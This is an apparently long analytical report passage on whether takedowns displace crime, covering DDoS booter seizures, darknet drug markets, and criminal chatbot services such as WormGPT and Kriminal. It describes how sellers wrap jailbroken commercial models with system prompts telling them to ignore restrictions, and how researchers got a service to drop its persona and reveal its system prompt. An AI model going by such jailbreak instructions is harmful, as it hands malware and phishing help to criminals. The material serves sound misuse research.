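The researchers hosted the warning page that visitors to seized domains landed on, and it recorded 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. The web analytics company Similarweb supplied traffic estimates for seized domains and their replacements. The researchers had four separate counts of attacks. Two came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, which are networks of decoy machines that attackers try to use for "UDP amplification". This technique, common among booters, makes other people's machines send large amounts of data to the victim. The third count came from alerts at customers of the network company NETSCOUT, and the fourth from the running totals that booters publish to impress buyers. The researchers also read forum posts and messages in booters' Telegram channels.

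The attack counts are the most valuable part because they do not depend on which booter a customer used. If someone moves from a seized booter to a surviving one and attacks the same victim, the decoys can still record the attack. The counts therefore measure the attacks that remain after displacement. Researchers do not have to trace individual customers or decide where they might have gone, whereas the displacement quotient requires a separate count for the places that might receive displaced crime.

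#### How quickly the sites came back

Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the Cambridge researchers' security group, rounds these medians to 20 and 40 hours. Most of the returning sites in the first wave kept nearly the same domain name and changed only the ending, as in a move from example.com to example.net. Some operators already owned spare domains, and several gave customers extra days on their subscriptions to make up for the interruption.

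Before the first wave of seizures, the seized domains together received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Their replacements settled at about 5,000 after two weeks. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90%, although their rounded daily figures imply closer to 75 to 80%. The second wave cut traffic to the replacement sites by a further 70%, but this time it recovered within two weeks, which suggests that the remaining customers were more committed.

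A booter that came back within a day under almost the same name still lost most of its visitors. Some may have assumed the site was gone for good, been frightened by the police warning, or been unable to find the new address. A major directory of booters closed after the first wave, and booters quickly vanished from search results. These obstacles are small compared with learning to run an uncensored model, so the loss of traffic is good evidence that people don't always follow a service when it reappears elsewhere.

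It is much weaker evidence that they stopped attacking people. The warning page recorded about 653,000 internet addresses, and a quarter of them visited more than one seized booter, so many users already knew of an alternative and tried it. The share who tried an alternative was probably higher, because a user who went straight from a seized booter to a working one would appear in these records only once. Internet addresses are also a poor way to count people, since one person can use several and a household can share one.

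#### What happened to the attacks

All four attack counts fell after the first wave. The last column of the table shows the coefficients from the researchers' models, converted to percentages with the formula above.

| Count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Simple fall | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
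| NETSCOUT (UDP attacks) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20 to 40%. All four estimates are statistically significant, but some are imprecise. For Hopscotch, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% fall to a 62% fall. NETSCOUT also counts attacks that use other techniques, and those did not fall significantly.

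Christmas may account for some of the drop, because two of the four counts also fell significantly in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The 2022 fall was more consistent across the counts, so the researchers think the seizures contributed, but they treat the measured drop as an upper bound on the effect.

Whatever the cause, the drop lasted at most about six weeks. By February 2023, attacks in the Hopscotch data had passed their earlier level, though the booters that had returned still lacked most of their earlier visitors. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks in the self-reported data, survived the seizures but did not grow faster than before. Most of the recovery in the self-reported totals came from small, new booters.

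Attack counts showed that the operation mostly delayed attacks. Data on only the seized booters and their replacements would have suggested that it stopped most of them. An AI provider that reports only how much misuse it blocked or how many accounts it banned has similarly limited evidence, because those figures don't show whether total misuse fell.

Visits and attacks measure different things, which may explain part of the gap. Many people who visit a booter's website may never launch an attack, while a few regular customers launch many. If casual visitors left for good and regular customers found another supplier, traffic would collapse and attacks would recover. Displacement theory predicts this pattern for casual and committed offenders, but the data do not follow individuals closely enough to confirm it.

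#### Why the second wave did so little

The second wave had no statistically significant effect on any of the four counts, but this does not rule out a real effect. The AmpPot estimate is a 33% fall, with a confidence interval from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, so on its own it is compatible with a large reduction. The booters' own totals are more precise and put the change between a 9% fall and a 9% rise. Together with the NETSCOUT figures, which are also fairly precise, they make a large effect unlikely.

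The second wave was smaller, which may be enough to explain the difference. The operators were also better prepared. Sites hit in the second wave were typically working again within two hours of the operator buying a new domain, compared with eight hours in the first. The share of domains registered in the United States, where the FBI could easily approach the companies involved, fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

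Selection probably mattered too. The first wave drove out 23 operators, at least two of whom openly gave up and tried to sell their site or find freelance work. Nearly all the operators hit in the second wave had already chosen to rebuild once. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may push out only operators who are weakly committed to the business. If that applies to AI misuse, the first safeguards a company adds would prevent the most misuse, and later ones would mostly apply to people who have already decided to get around them.

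#### Earlier action against booters

The December 2018 operation was much smaller but had more lasting effects on the market. It took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest, and attacks stayed about a third below the expected level for ten weeks. The surviving large booter ended up with about 60% of the market. Vu and colleagues say that the 2018 recovery took about as long as the 2022 recovery, which they found took six weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the ten weeks reported in the earlier paper.

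Collier and colleagues also noticed an apparent change of method. From March 2019, the booters' own attack totals started to grow again, while the number of UDP amplification attacks recorded by decoy machines stayed roughly flat. The researchers believe, partly from separate interviews and observation in booter communities, that booters were moving to attacks sent directly from networks of hijacked computers, which the decoys could not detect. A study using only the decoy data would have counted this tactical displacement as prevention.

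Some booters sell attacks under their own name but pass the orders to a few larger booters, much as a jailbroken wrapper depends on the provider behind it. When police closed a large booter called Webstresser in April 2018, several smaller ones also disappeared, and Collier and colleagues think they had been reselling its attacks. In the 2022 data, ten suppliers received 97% of the orders that other programs sent automatically to seized booters. Some of those programs kept sending orders for months, apparently because nobody had noticed that the supplier was gone. Closing one supplier can therefore disable many services that look independent, at least until they find another.

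After the Webstresser shutdown, attacks worldwide fell by 21% for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge.

Police and companies have also made booters harder to find or pay for without closing them. In October 2016, HackForums, a large forum where booters advertised, removed its booter section and banned booter adverts. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, the longest effect in the study. A replacement forum opened a few months later but attracted only about 800 members before it closed in 2018. The ban was probably not the only cause of the fall, since police in several countries arrested 34 booter users and cautioned or interviewed about 100 suspects in the middle of those 13 weeks. Even so, the case suggests that customers need somewhere to learn which sellers are reliable, and people looking for a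 substitute for a mainstream chatbot have the same need.

One of the few figures on individual switching comes from PayPal's closure of accounts linked to booters. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one large booter, vDOS, in which only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The rest could have kept the same supplier and product just by learning a new way to pay. Some of them probably moved to a booter that was easier to pay, so the 11% measures loyalty to one supplier and is weak evidence of how many gave up attacks. vDOS probably remained profitable despite losing these customers.

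The study of a British advertising campaign comes closest to having a control group. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, warning them that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on both British and American targets had been rising before the campaign. During it, attacks on American targets rose faster, while attacks on British targets levelled off. Since the adverts ran only in Britain, and booter users in both countries use the same forums, it is difficult to think of another event that would have affected only one country. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds and that the effect disappeared soon after it ended. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

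A person sees a warning like this at about the same point as he would see a chatbot's refusal, after typing what he wants but before doing any harm. Unlike a refusal with a one-line apology, the advert gave him a reason to reconsider by warning him that the police were interested.

### Drug dealers after a market closes

Darknet markets are websites, reachable through Tor, where dealers sell mostly illegal drugs for cryptocurrency. Buyers leave public feedback after most purchases, so researchers can estimate sales. Dealers depend on their reputations and often keep the same name from one market to the next, so researchers can also try to follow individual dealers, which was hardly possible with the booter data.

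Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, studied Operation Onymous, in which American and European police closed several markets in November 2014. The researchers used copies of pages from five large markets, three that police had closed (Silk Road 2, Hydra and Cloud-Nine) and two that had survived (Agora and Evolution). The data covered 7,280 dealers over 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. Many pages were missing because sites on Tor often fail to load, so the researchers judged the data too patchy for an interrupted time series and looked at broad trends instead.

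They then checked which dealers were still selling on Agora or Evolution after the operation.

| Where the dealer sold before the operation | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

The first row on its own makes closing a market look more effective at stopping dealers than it was. Total sales fell for only about nine weeks, and by early 2015 they were well above their level before the operation. The number of active dealers also recovered almost completely. Prices would be expected to rise if drugs had become scarce, but they did not rise noticeably.

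Both findings can be true if new dealers replaced the old ones, or if dealers already on the surviving markets sold more. Many of the missing dealers may also have come back under new names. The researchers matched names that were spelled similarly, so a dealer who chose an entirely different name would appear to have quit, as would one who moved to a smaller market or went back to selling in person. The 8% is therefore the lowest plausible figure for displacement. Some turnover is also normal, since about a fifth of the dealers on markets the police never touched were missing after 12 weeks.

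An AI company that bans an account also doesn't know whether its owner has stopped or moved to another service. In the drug markets, total sales can recover after a shutdown even when almost no identifiable people have moved to another market.

As the third row of the table shows, dealers who already had accounts on a surviving market mostly kept selling, because they could move their business to a place where they had a reputation. A ban may likewise do little to hinder offenders who already use several AI models. But people who use several services are probably also more committed, so the table can't show how much of the 89% is due to having a second account.

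The operation also reduced sales on Agora and Evolution, which the police had not closed, and fewer new dealers signed up. This is the diffusion of benefits that Clarke and Weisburd described, and it wore off within about two months. Meanwhile, buyers seem to have bought from fewer dealers, perhaps those they trusted most.

### When police run the market first

In early July 2017, the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the leading market, without saying that it was responsible. Many of AlphaBay's users assumed that the owners had disappeared or run into trouble, and moved to a smaller market called Hansa, which the Dutch police had already secretly taken over. The Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days, switched off the encryption of private messages, and collected personal information such as buyers' street addresses. They closed it in the second half of July and announced what they had done. Researchers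 usually call the combined action Operation Bayonet, but *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) uses that name for the AlphaBay part and "GraveSac" for the Hansa part. It describes the two together as a shift in police strategy.

The sequence depended on displacement, because the police expected the closure of one market to push its users into another, where officers were waiting. Barr and Pease called displacement a tool of crime control, and this is an unusually literal example.

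van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at where dealers went next. The main refuge was Dream Market, whose forum had been gaining about 20 users a day and gained more than 60 a day from July. They identified 220 dealers who joined between 1 July and 1 September, and looked up each one in Grams, a search engine that listed dealers across markets by username and by PGP key, a cryptographic key that works like a signature.

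The researchers traced 131 of the 220 dealers to earlier markets. About half of the 220 came from AlphaBay alone, 8% had sold on both AlphaBay and Hansa, 2% came from Hansa alone, and the remaining 40% had no visible history. (The paper's text gives 40% for AlphaBay, but its chart and the total of 131 fit 50%.) Two-thirds of the traced dealers had kept both their name and their key.

Dealers from AlphaBay arrived in large numbers soon after it closed, under recognisable identities. After the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, the number of arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off and the number of dealers without a history grew. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think that many of these were experienced dealers who had abandoned their old identities because the police might know them. They found a handful who had tried to start afresh but gave themselves away, for example by registering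 a new key with an old email address.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. Hansa was a small market before AlphaBay closed, so few dealers would have come from it whatever the police did. Some of the dealers without a history were presumably new. The study followed dealers for only about six weeks after Hansa closed, and nobody can repeat it with the same tool because Grams shut down in December 2017.

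Chua (2021), in *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web*, instead measured trust by comparing the earnings of the best-rated dealers with those of other dealers. Buyers who distrust a market are less willing to take a chance on a dealer with an average rating, so the best-rated dealers earn relatively more. By this measure, trust on Dream Market fell significantly in response to the police impersonation at Hansa, but not to the closure of AlphaBay.

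Together, the two studies explain why a covert takeover could do more damage than a closure. When police close a market, a dealer loses his shop but can take his name, key and reputation to the next one. If the police may have been reading his messages for a month, he has to choose between keeping an identity they could recognise and losing his customers. Chua's result suggests that dealers who started again did so just as buyers had become more reluctant to buy from strangers. Unlike after a closure, buyers also learned that the next market they joined might belong to the police.

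Neither study shows that people bought fewer drugs. Disrupting trust and dealers' identities is a step towards that result, but market operators can repair both. According to the Global Initiative, a research organisation that studies organised crime, a later market called Archetyp attracted displaced dealers partly by letting them prove their earlier identities with their PGP keys and so keep their reputations.

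Britain's National Crime Agency used a similar idea against booters. Before the seizures of December 2022, it set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after about a week. The agency revealed the trick in March 2023, and some forum users then warned each other to avoid such sites altogether. Vu and colleagues found that HackForums users were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, but could not tell how much of the change was due to the fake sites.

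Criminal chatbot services seem exposed to this tactic because their customers give their prompts and payment details to a seller they have never met. Downloaded models are not exposed in the same way, so distrust of criminal services might push people with the necessary skill towards running a downloaded model themselves.

### Interventions on AI services

Actions against AI services are more relevant here than shutdowns of booters or drug markets, but they lack a ready-made count of victims like the one decoy machines provide. Each action would need different evidence to show displacement.

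Microsoft has taken legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which resold access to Microsoft's image models. Like a booter takedown, this targets one seller and leaves others in business. Microsoft can count suspicious requests to its own systems before and after such an action, but that count could fall even if every customer had moved to other image generators, including ones they could run themselves. Finding out whether the customers stopped would also require data on their use of those generators.

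The image-model website Civitai removed models depicting real people in 2025, and some reportedly reappeared on Hugging Face. This is displacement of supply, but users may not have followed. In the booter studies, booters came back within a day or two and still lost most of their visitors. Comparing downloads of the same models on both sites before and after the removal would better measure whether users moved, though it would miss people who kept using copies already saved on their own computers.

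The limits that xAI put on Grok's image generation in early 2026 are a closer match for a tightened safeguard, because Grok stayed open and refused more requests. A before-and-after study could count the abusive images posted on the social network X each week, whichever tool made them. This would work like the count of attacks in the booter studies, and would include images from people who switched to another tool but still posted on X. If the number fell, the researchers would still need to check whether people were posting the images somewhere else.

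Providers' reports track individual offenders more closely than these studies do. But OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had gone ahead if the user it had refused had not come back. Cases like this therefore can't show what share of refused users give up or move to another model. The companies also choose which investigations to publish.

A direct test would track misuse across several providers before and after one of them tightened its safeguards. The providers would have to agree on what counts as misuse and share their counts, and someone would have to estimate misuse of privately run models. A second country could serve as a control, as with the British adverts, if a company introduced a new filter there some months later than in the first and users did not disguise their location. A rise in misuse at rival providers in only the first country would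 be much better evidence of displacement than a rise everywhere.

### Takedowns and refusals

Even good estimates from booters and drug markets can't simply be applied to chatbots, because a takedown cuts off all of a supplier's customers, while a refusal turns away one person over one request. After a takedown, all the customers need a new supplier on the same day, including those who had never thought of leaving. They can warn one another and share new addresses, and rivals know there are customers to win. After a refusal, the chatbot is still available to everyone else, and to the person it refused if they ask for something different or word the request better.

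Displacement is in some ways easier after a refusal than after a shutdown. The attack market took about six weeks to recover, partly because new booters had to set up and customers had to find them. A refused chatbot user does not have to wait, because other models are already available. He has also had no warning from the police, and often no sign that anyone has noticed him.

A takedown happens once and its effect fades as suppliers return, whereas a safeguard applies to every new request for as long as the company maintains it. That includes requests from people who are trying to misuse a model for the first time and don't know where else to go. The British adverts similarly reached each new searcher while they ran, and attacks on Britain stopped growing for about six months. Unlike a seized booter, a mainstream chatbot that refuses such requests also keeps many of its users, because it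 remains useful for everything else they do.

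## What criminal chatbot services turn out to be

A user refused by a mainstream chatbot can subscribe to one advertised as never refusing. The service may be a wrapper around a jailbroken mainstream model, in which case the customer is still using a safeguarded model through a middleman. Or the seller may run an uncensored model on their own machines, where no AI company can see the customer's requests. Sellers often misdescribe which model they use, so investigators have had to identify it from the service's code, network traffic and answers.

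### The Malla study

The most systematic study of criminal chatbot services is *Malla* (short for "malicious LLM applications"), by Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024). They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised a malicious chatbot, and these described 14 separate services.

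The researchers also found 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can publish a chatbot that uses an existing model. That brings their total to 212. They put malicious requests to each suspicious chatbot three times and counted it if even one of the three answers was usable, so some of the 198 may have been role-play characters that would say almost anything, rather than tools made for crime.

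The researchers obtained nine of the 14 paid services, seven by buying them and two as free trial copies. They identified the models behind WolfGPT and Evil-GPT from the source code, XXXGPT's from its hosting page, and BadGPT's from network traffic. The evidence for DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT was less conclusive, so the researchers trained a program to recognise models by their answers. They put 20 requests for malicious code to each of six candidate models, six times at each of 21 settings of the parameter that controls how varied the answers are. A few attempts failed, leaving 15,114 answers for training the program.

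In testing, about 87% of the answers the program attributed to a model came from that model, and it correctly identified about 87% of each model's answers (precision and recall of 0.87). It can only choose among six candidate models, so it would have mislabelled a service that used any other. But all three results agreed with other clues, such as DarkGPT's description of itself and a model name in EscapeGPT's traffic.

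Six of the seven services with identified back ends ran on OpenAI's models. The seventh, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The study's other two samples, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts, so, like the OpenAI-based services, they needed a model with safeguards.

Lin and colleagues describe the market differently because they class two of the OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, as uncensored. These older models would write malware without a jailbreak, but they ran only on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could see the requests and stop answering them. When OpenAI retired both models on 4 January 2024, three of the nine services (WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT) stopped working. The retirement was a routine change, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was aiming at criminals.

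By March 2024, only four of the nine services were still running, but 24 of the 25 adverts were still up, so counting adverts would have shown almost no change in the market.

Among the public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, 196 of 198 used models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The two websites decided which models their users could choose, so this figure is weak evidence about paid services. Hosts may also act slowly. The researchers reported the projects to both sites in the autumn of 2023, but 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available the following March.

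### What the buyers got

The researchers tested the nine services with 31 requests taken from the sellers' own adverts, making each request three times: 21 for malware, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. The last three columns of the table show the share of answers that passed a basic check. Code had to compile, an email had to be readable for a general audience according to a standard formula, and a website had to work in a browser.

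| Service | Back end | Price | Code | Emails | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | Not identified | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 13% |
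| FreedomGPT | Uncensored Llama 2 | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | Not identified | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

The email and website columns rest on only about 15 answers per service, compared with 63 for the code column, so small differences in those two columns mean nothing. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT used the same model, but their code compiled 67%, 22% and 5% of the time. Most of that gap probably comes from how well each seller got around the model's safeguards. Lin and colleagues list BadGPT as a safeguarded model with no jailbreak, so its customers may have been paying $120 a month for ordinary GPT-3.5. A higher price didn't reliably mean better quality either, since Evil-GPT cost $10 and did better than BadGPT on every measure.

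Even the successful answers were of limited use. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, missed nearly all the code that compiled. But when the researchers asked for attacks on two specific weaknesses in a call-centre program, none of the 22 that compiled worked. Most only printed a description of the weakness or fetched a web page about it. Seven of 39 attacks succeeded against a training program that is full of simple flaws by design.

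The malicious chatbots' phishing was less convincing than what criminals had produced without AI. The researchers showed 83 people a mixture of genuine messages, phishing from before GPT-3.5, and phishing written by the chatbots. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of the older ones. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants also mistook 39% of the genuine emails for phishing, so they were much more suspicious than someone reading email at work, and the researchers had removed sender addresses and links. Neither problem obviously favours one kind of phishing, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages.

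Buyers could have gotten much of what these services sold without paying. Lin and colleagues collected 96 jailbreak prompts that were free online and still worked on GPT-3.5, and compared the code they produced with code from five of the services. Each service's code was more similar to the code from the free prompts than to the other services' code. EscapeGPT's jailbreak appeared to be a version of one already published.

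All these results come from models that are several generations old, and a wrapper around a current model would write far better code and emails. Later investigations show that the findings about how the services work have held up better.

### Investigations of named services

Most of the later evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. ThreatDown, for example, is the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). It ends its own page about Kriminal by telling readers that they have six months to prepare. These companies also choose which services to write about, and a chatbot that doesn't work is less interesting to readers. Their statements about danger therefore deserve more doubt than their technical findings, several of which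 make the services look less impressive than the adverts do.

#### WormGPT and FraudGPT

WormGPT appeared in the summer of 2023 and became the best-known criminal chatbot service. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group. Its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware and phishing templates, but there is no evidence for this beyond his word. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, which they list at €109 a month, but never received access. The creator closed it after the press exposed him.

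FraudGPT appeared at about the same time. The researchers also paid for it, at a listed price of €90 a month, and again received nothing. They never learned whether it used a model, or which one. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that services now using the name are basic wrappers around jailbroken commercial models, but gives no technical evidence.

#### WormGPT variants on Grok and Mixtral

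Other sellers have used the WormGPT name ever since. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of these products, both sold on the criminal site BreachForums. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that one appeared to be a wrapper around xAI's Grok and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. In both, the seller had used a system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with each customer's request) to tell the model to ignore its restrictions. Sellers of such tools typically charge €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation.

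Cato concluded that neither product was a new model. xAI and Mistral did not answer The Record's questions, so neither confirmed this. Identifying a product's model as Mixtral also doesn't show who runs the model, because a seller can run it himself or rent access from a hosting company.

#### WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Unit 42 tested two later services. The first, WormGPT 4, went on sale in September 2025 at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Lifetime access cost less than five monthly payments, which may mean the seller did not expect to stay in business for long. Unit 42 asked the service for a program to lock every PDF file on a Windows computer, and it produced one, along with a ransom note. Unit 42 calls the program functional but does not describe running it.

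The sellers of WormGPT 4 would not say whether they had trained a model or were jailbreaking someone else's. Unit 42's evidence does not support its description of WormGPT 4 as a "purpose-built" model.

KawaiiGPT is free, and its developer says it is a custom model, not a jailbroken one. In Unit 42's tests, it wrote a phishing email, a ransom note and simple programs for moving through a network and stealing emails. Unit 42 did not establish which model the tool runs on. Setup often took less than five minutes, which leaves little time to download a large model, and a progress report from the developer mentioned Grok and Claude. These details suggest that KawaiiGPT sends its requests to models hosted elsewhere, but they are far from proof.

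#### DIG AI

The security company Resecurity found DIG AI on Tor in September 2025. The service is free and requires no account. Resecurity reported that it answered questions about explosives, drugs and fraud, and wrote code for breaking into websites (Help Net Security, *DIG AI*). Resecurity judged the output good enough for real crimes but published no measurements.

DIG AI's back end is unknown. Its operator says it uses "ChatGPT Turbo". According to Red Hot Cyber, he also says it runs on his own infrastructure without outside cloud services. These claims conflict, because OpenAI has never released its Turbo models for download. Some requests took three to five minutes, which Resecurity reads as a sign of limited computing power. That would fit an open model running on the operator's own modest machines, but an overloaded wrapper could be just as slow.

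#### Kriminal

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026, is the most thorough of these investigations. It examines Kriminal, which its seller advertised as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets one program use another). The researchers found that the code of Kriminal's website lists Grok as the main engine for all its conversations. When they asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it identified itself as Grok. It also displayed its whole system prompt on request.

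The code and the chatbot both point to xAI, which is good evidence that it supplies the model. The code lists Grok 3 models, while the chatbot called itself Grok 4. The code deserves more weight on the version because models often misidentify themselves. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but Todd points out that nothing else confirmed this, and the code does not show how the seller obtained access. For some specialised tasks, Kriminal rents Llama and Mistral models through a company called OpenRouter.

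Paid plans cost from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. ThreatDown focused on where the answers came from and did not measure how useful they were.

#### Luciferus

The seller of Luciferus, which Sophos found on a criminal forum in August 2026, claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Sophos's only reported test was the malware request described earlier. Its researchers still described Luciferus as relying on an uncensored local model, which is a firmer conclusion than a low-confidence guess supports.

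#### A leaked WormGPT

Investigators usually see these services only from the outside, but the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, in Saint Petersburg, studied the leaked source code of another service called WormGPT. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports that it contained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model.

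The seller had advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, but neither feature existed. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, the model drew its answers from public articles about cybersecurity, and its system prompt instructed it to act as an AI without limits. Services of this kind sell for $60 to $700. Positive Technologies also has products to sell, but this finding makes the tool look less dangerous, so the company is unlikely to have invented it to frighten customers.

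### Wrappers and self-hosted services

The next table sorts the services by who could stop the model from answering. It leaves out CodeGPT and MakerGPT, along with the four later services whose back ends nobody has established (FraudGPT, WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT and DIG AI).

| Service | Back end | Main evidence | Who could cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six services in the Malla study | OpenAI models | Code, traffic, hosting page or classifier | OpenAI |
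| WormGPT variant | Grok | Cato's examination | xAI |
| Kriminal | Mainly Grok | Website code and the chatbot's own answers | xAI |
| FreedomGPT | Uncensored Llama 2 | Classifier and seller's files | No AI developer |
| Original WormGPT | GPT-J | Press and industry reports | No AI developer |
| WormGPT variant | Mixtral | Cato's examination | No AI developer, perhaps a hosting company |
| Luciferus | Qwen | Sophos's low-confidence judgement | No AI developer, perhaps a hosting company |
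| Leaked WormGPT | Mistral-7B | Source code | No AI developer, perhaps a hosting company |

Eight of these 13 services depended on a model that its developer still controlled. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share of about 36% to 82%, and this sample is not random. Six of the eight come from one study of the market in 2023, when open models were much weaker. Of the five services examined after 2023, two used a company's model and three used an open one. Services that use a company's model may also be easier to identify, because the provider's name often appears in their code or traffic.

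Broader descriptions of the market do not narrow the range. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) summarises an academic study of criminal forums, which found that many of the products were wrappers. Oleg Skulkin of the Russian security company BI.ZONE told Vedomosti that a seller's "own model" is usually an adapted open one. Neither source gives a count. Rapid7 says that current WormGPT variants are often wrappers around Grok or Mixtral, but Cato found the same two models, so this may be the same evidence. A reasonable guess is that about half of the services are wrappers, though the share of customers who use them could be quite different.

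Providers have a good opportunity to act against wrappers, because a wrapper attaches the same instructions to every customer's request. ThreatDown obtained Kriminal's instructions in full, so xAI could search its traffic for that text, then find and close the seller's account. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato told The Record that xAI could in theory do this, but called it a "cat-and-mouse game", since the seller can reword the instructions and open a new account. Microsoft's legal action against Storm-2139 had a similar target.

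Stolen access makes misuse harder to detect. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool whose buyers paste in access keys stolen from customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests then come from the account of a legitimate business, which also pays for them. Blocking the key interrupts that business's work, and the criminal can paste in another.

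A wrapper also protects its customers from account bans. The provider sees only the seller's account, which combines requests from perhaps hundreds of people. It can close that account but cannot identify the customers, who can subscribe to another service the next day.

ThreatDown argues that Kriminal's dependence on so many legitimate companies makes it resilient. One company hosts the website, another handles payments, others supply the models, and none of them sees the whole operation. But some of these companies matter more than others. If xAI closed the account, the seller would lose the model that runs all his conversations and would have to rebuild the service around another. He could do so fairly quickly, since he already rents several, but the new model might refuse more or do worse work.

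None of this applies to a seller who runs an open model himself. Sophos points out that such services last longer because no AI company can patch them. They still need a website, a way to take payment and somewhere to advertise, so police could close one as they have closed booters. But the seller would keep the model and could return under another name.

A criminal chatbot service is not necessarily capable just because the model's developer can't control it. The leaked WormGPT was beyond Mistral's control but could do little more than repackage public articles. Nikita Pryamukhin of the Russian security company Solar told Vedomosti that removing a model's restrictions does not make it more intelligent.

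The difference between the two kinds of service also affects how researchers should count displacement. In the invented example used earlier, misuse fell by 600 acts a month on the safeguarded services and rose by 150 elsewhere, which gives a weighted displacement quotient of −0.25. Suppose that 75 of those 150 acts went through wrappers back to the safeguarded models without the providers noticing. Misuse of the safeguarded models then fell by only 525 acts, misuse elsewhere rose by 75, and the quotient becomes −0.14. The total reduction is still 450 acts, but more of the remaining misuse passes through the providers' own systems, where better detection could stop it.

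### Fraud on the buyers

Buyers run a serious risk of getting nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for ten services, and three of them (WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT) never delivered. Other people on criminal forums reported similar losses. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, refused to deal with the researchers after they asked how well it worked, so buyers may also find it hard to check a product before paying.

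Some of the services that did arrive were nearly useless. Of the 12 services that the researchers either received or paid for in vain, only four wrote code that compiled more than half the time. A buyer who wanted malware and tried those 12 in random order would have needed 2.6 attempts on average to find one of the four. At typical prices, he could lose $100 or $200 before finding a tool that worked. That might well deter a teenager, though it would hardly matter to a professional fraudster.

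Pryamukhin notes that cheated buyers have little recourse because they are unlikely to go to the police. Buyers may also lose their anonymity. According to Help Net Security's report on stolen keys, a 2026 breach of a service called WormGPT exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. On their forums, offenders argue about quality and worry that sellers are recording what customers type.

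Rational choice theory predicts that these risks will put some refused users off buying. How much misuse that prevents depends on what they do instead. Fraud by sellers does not discourage anyone from trying a free jailbreak or downloading an uncensored model, and it may make these options look better. Skulkin says that the main customers of criminal services are beginners who don't want to bypass safeguards or set up a model themselves, so part of what these services sell is help with running an open model. Beginners are also the buyers least able to recognise a fake.

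### How many people use them

Sellers offer many criminal chatbots, but there is much less evidence about how many people use them, and most of that evidence comes from the sellers.

| Service | Reported size | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
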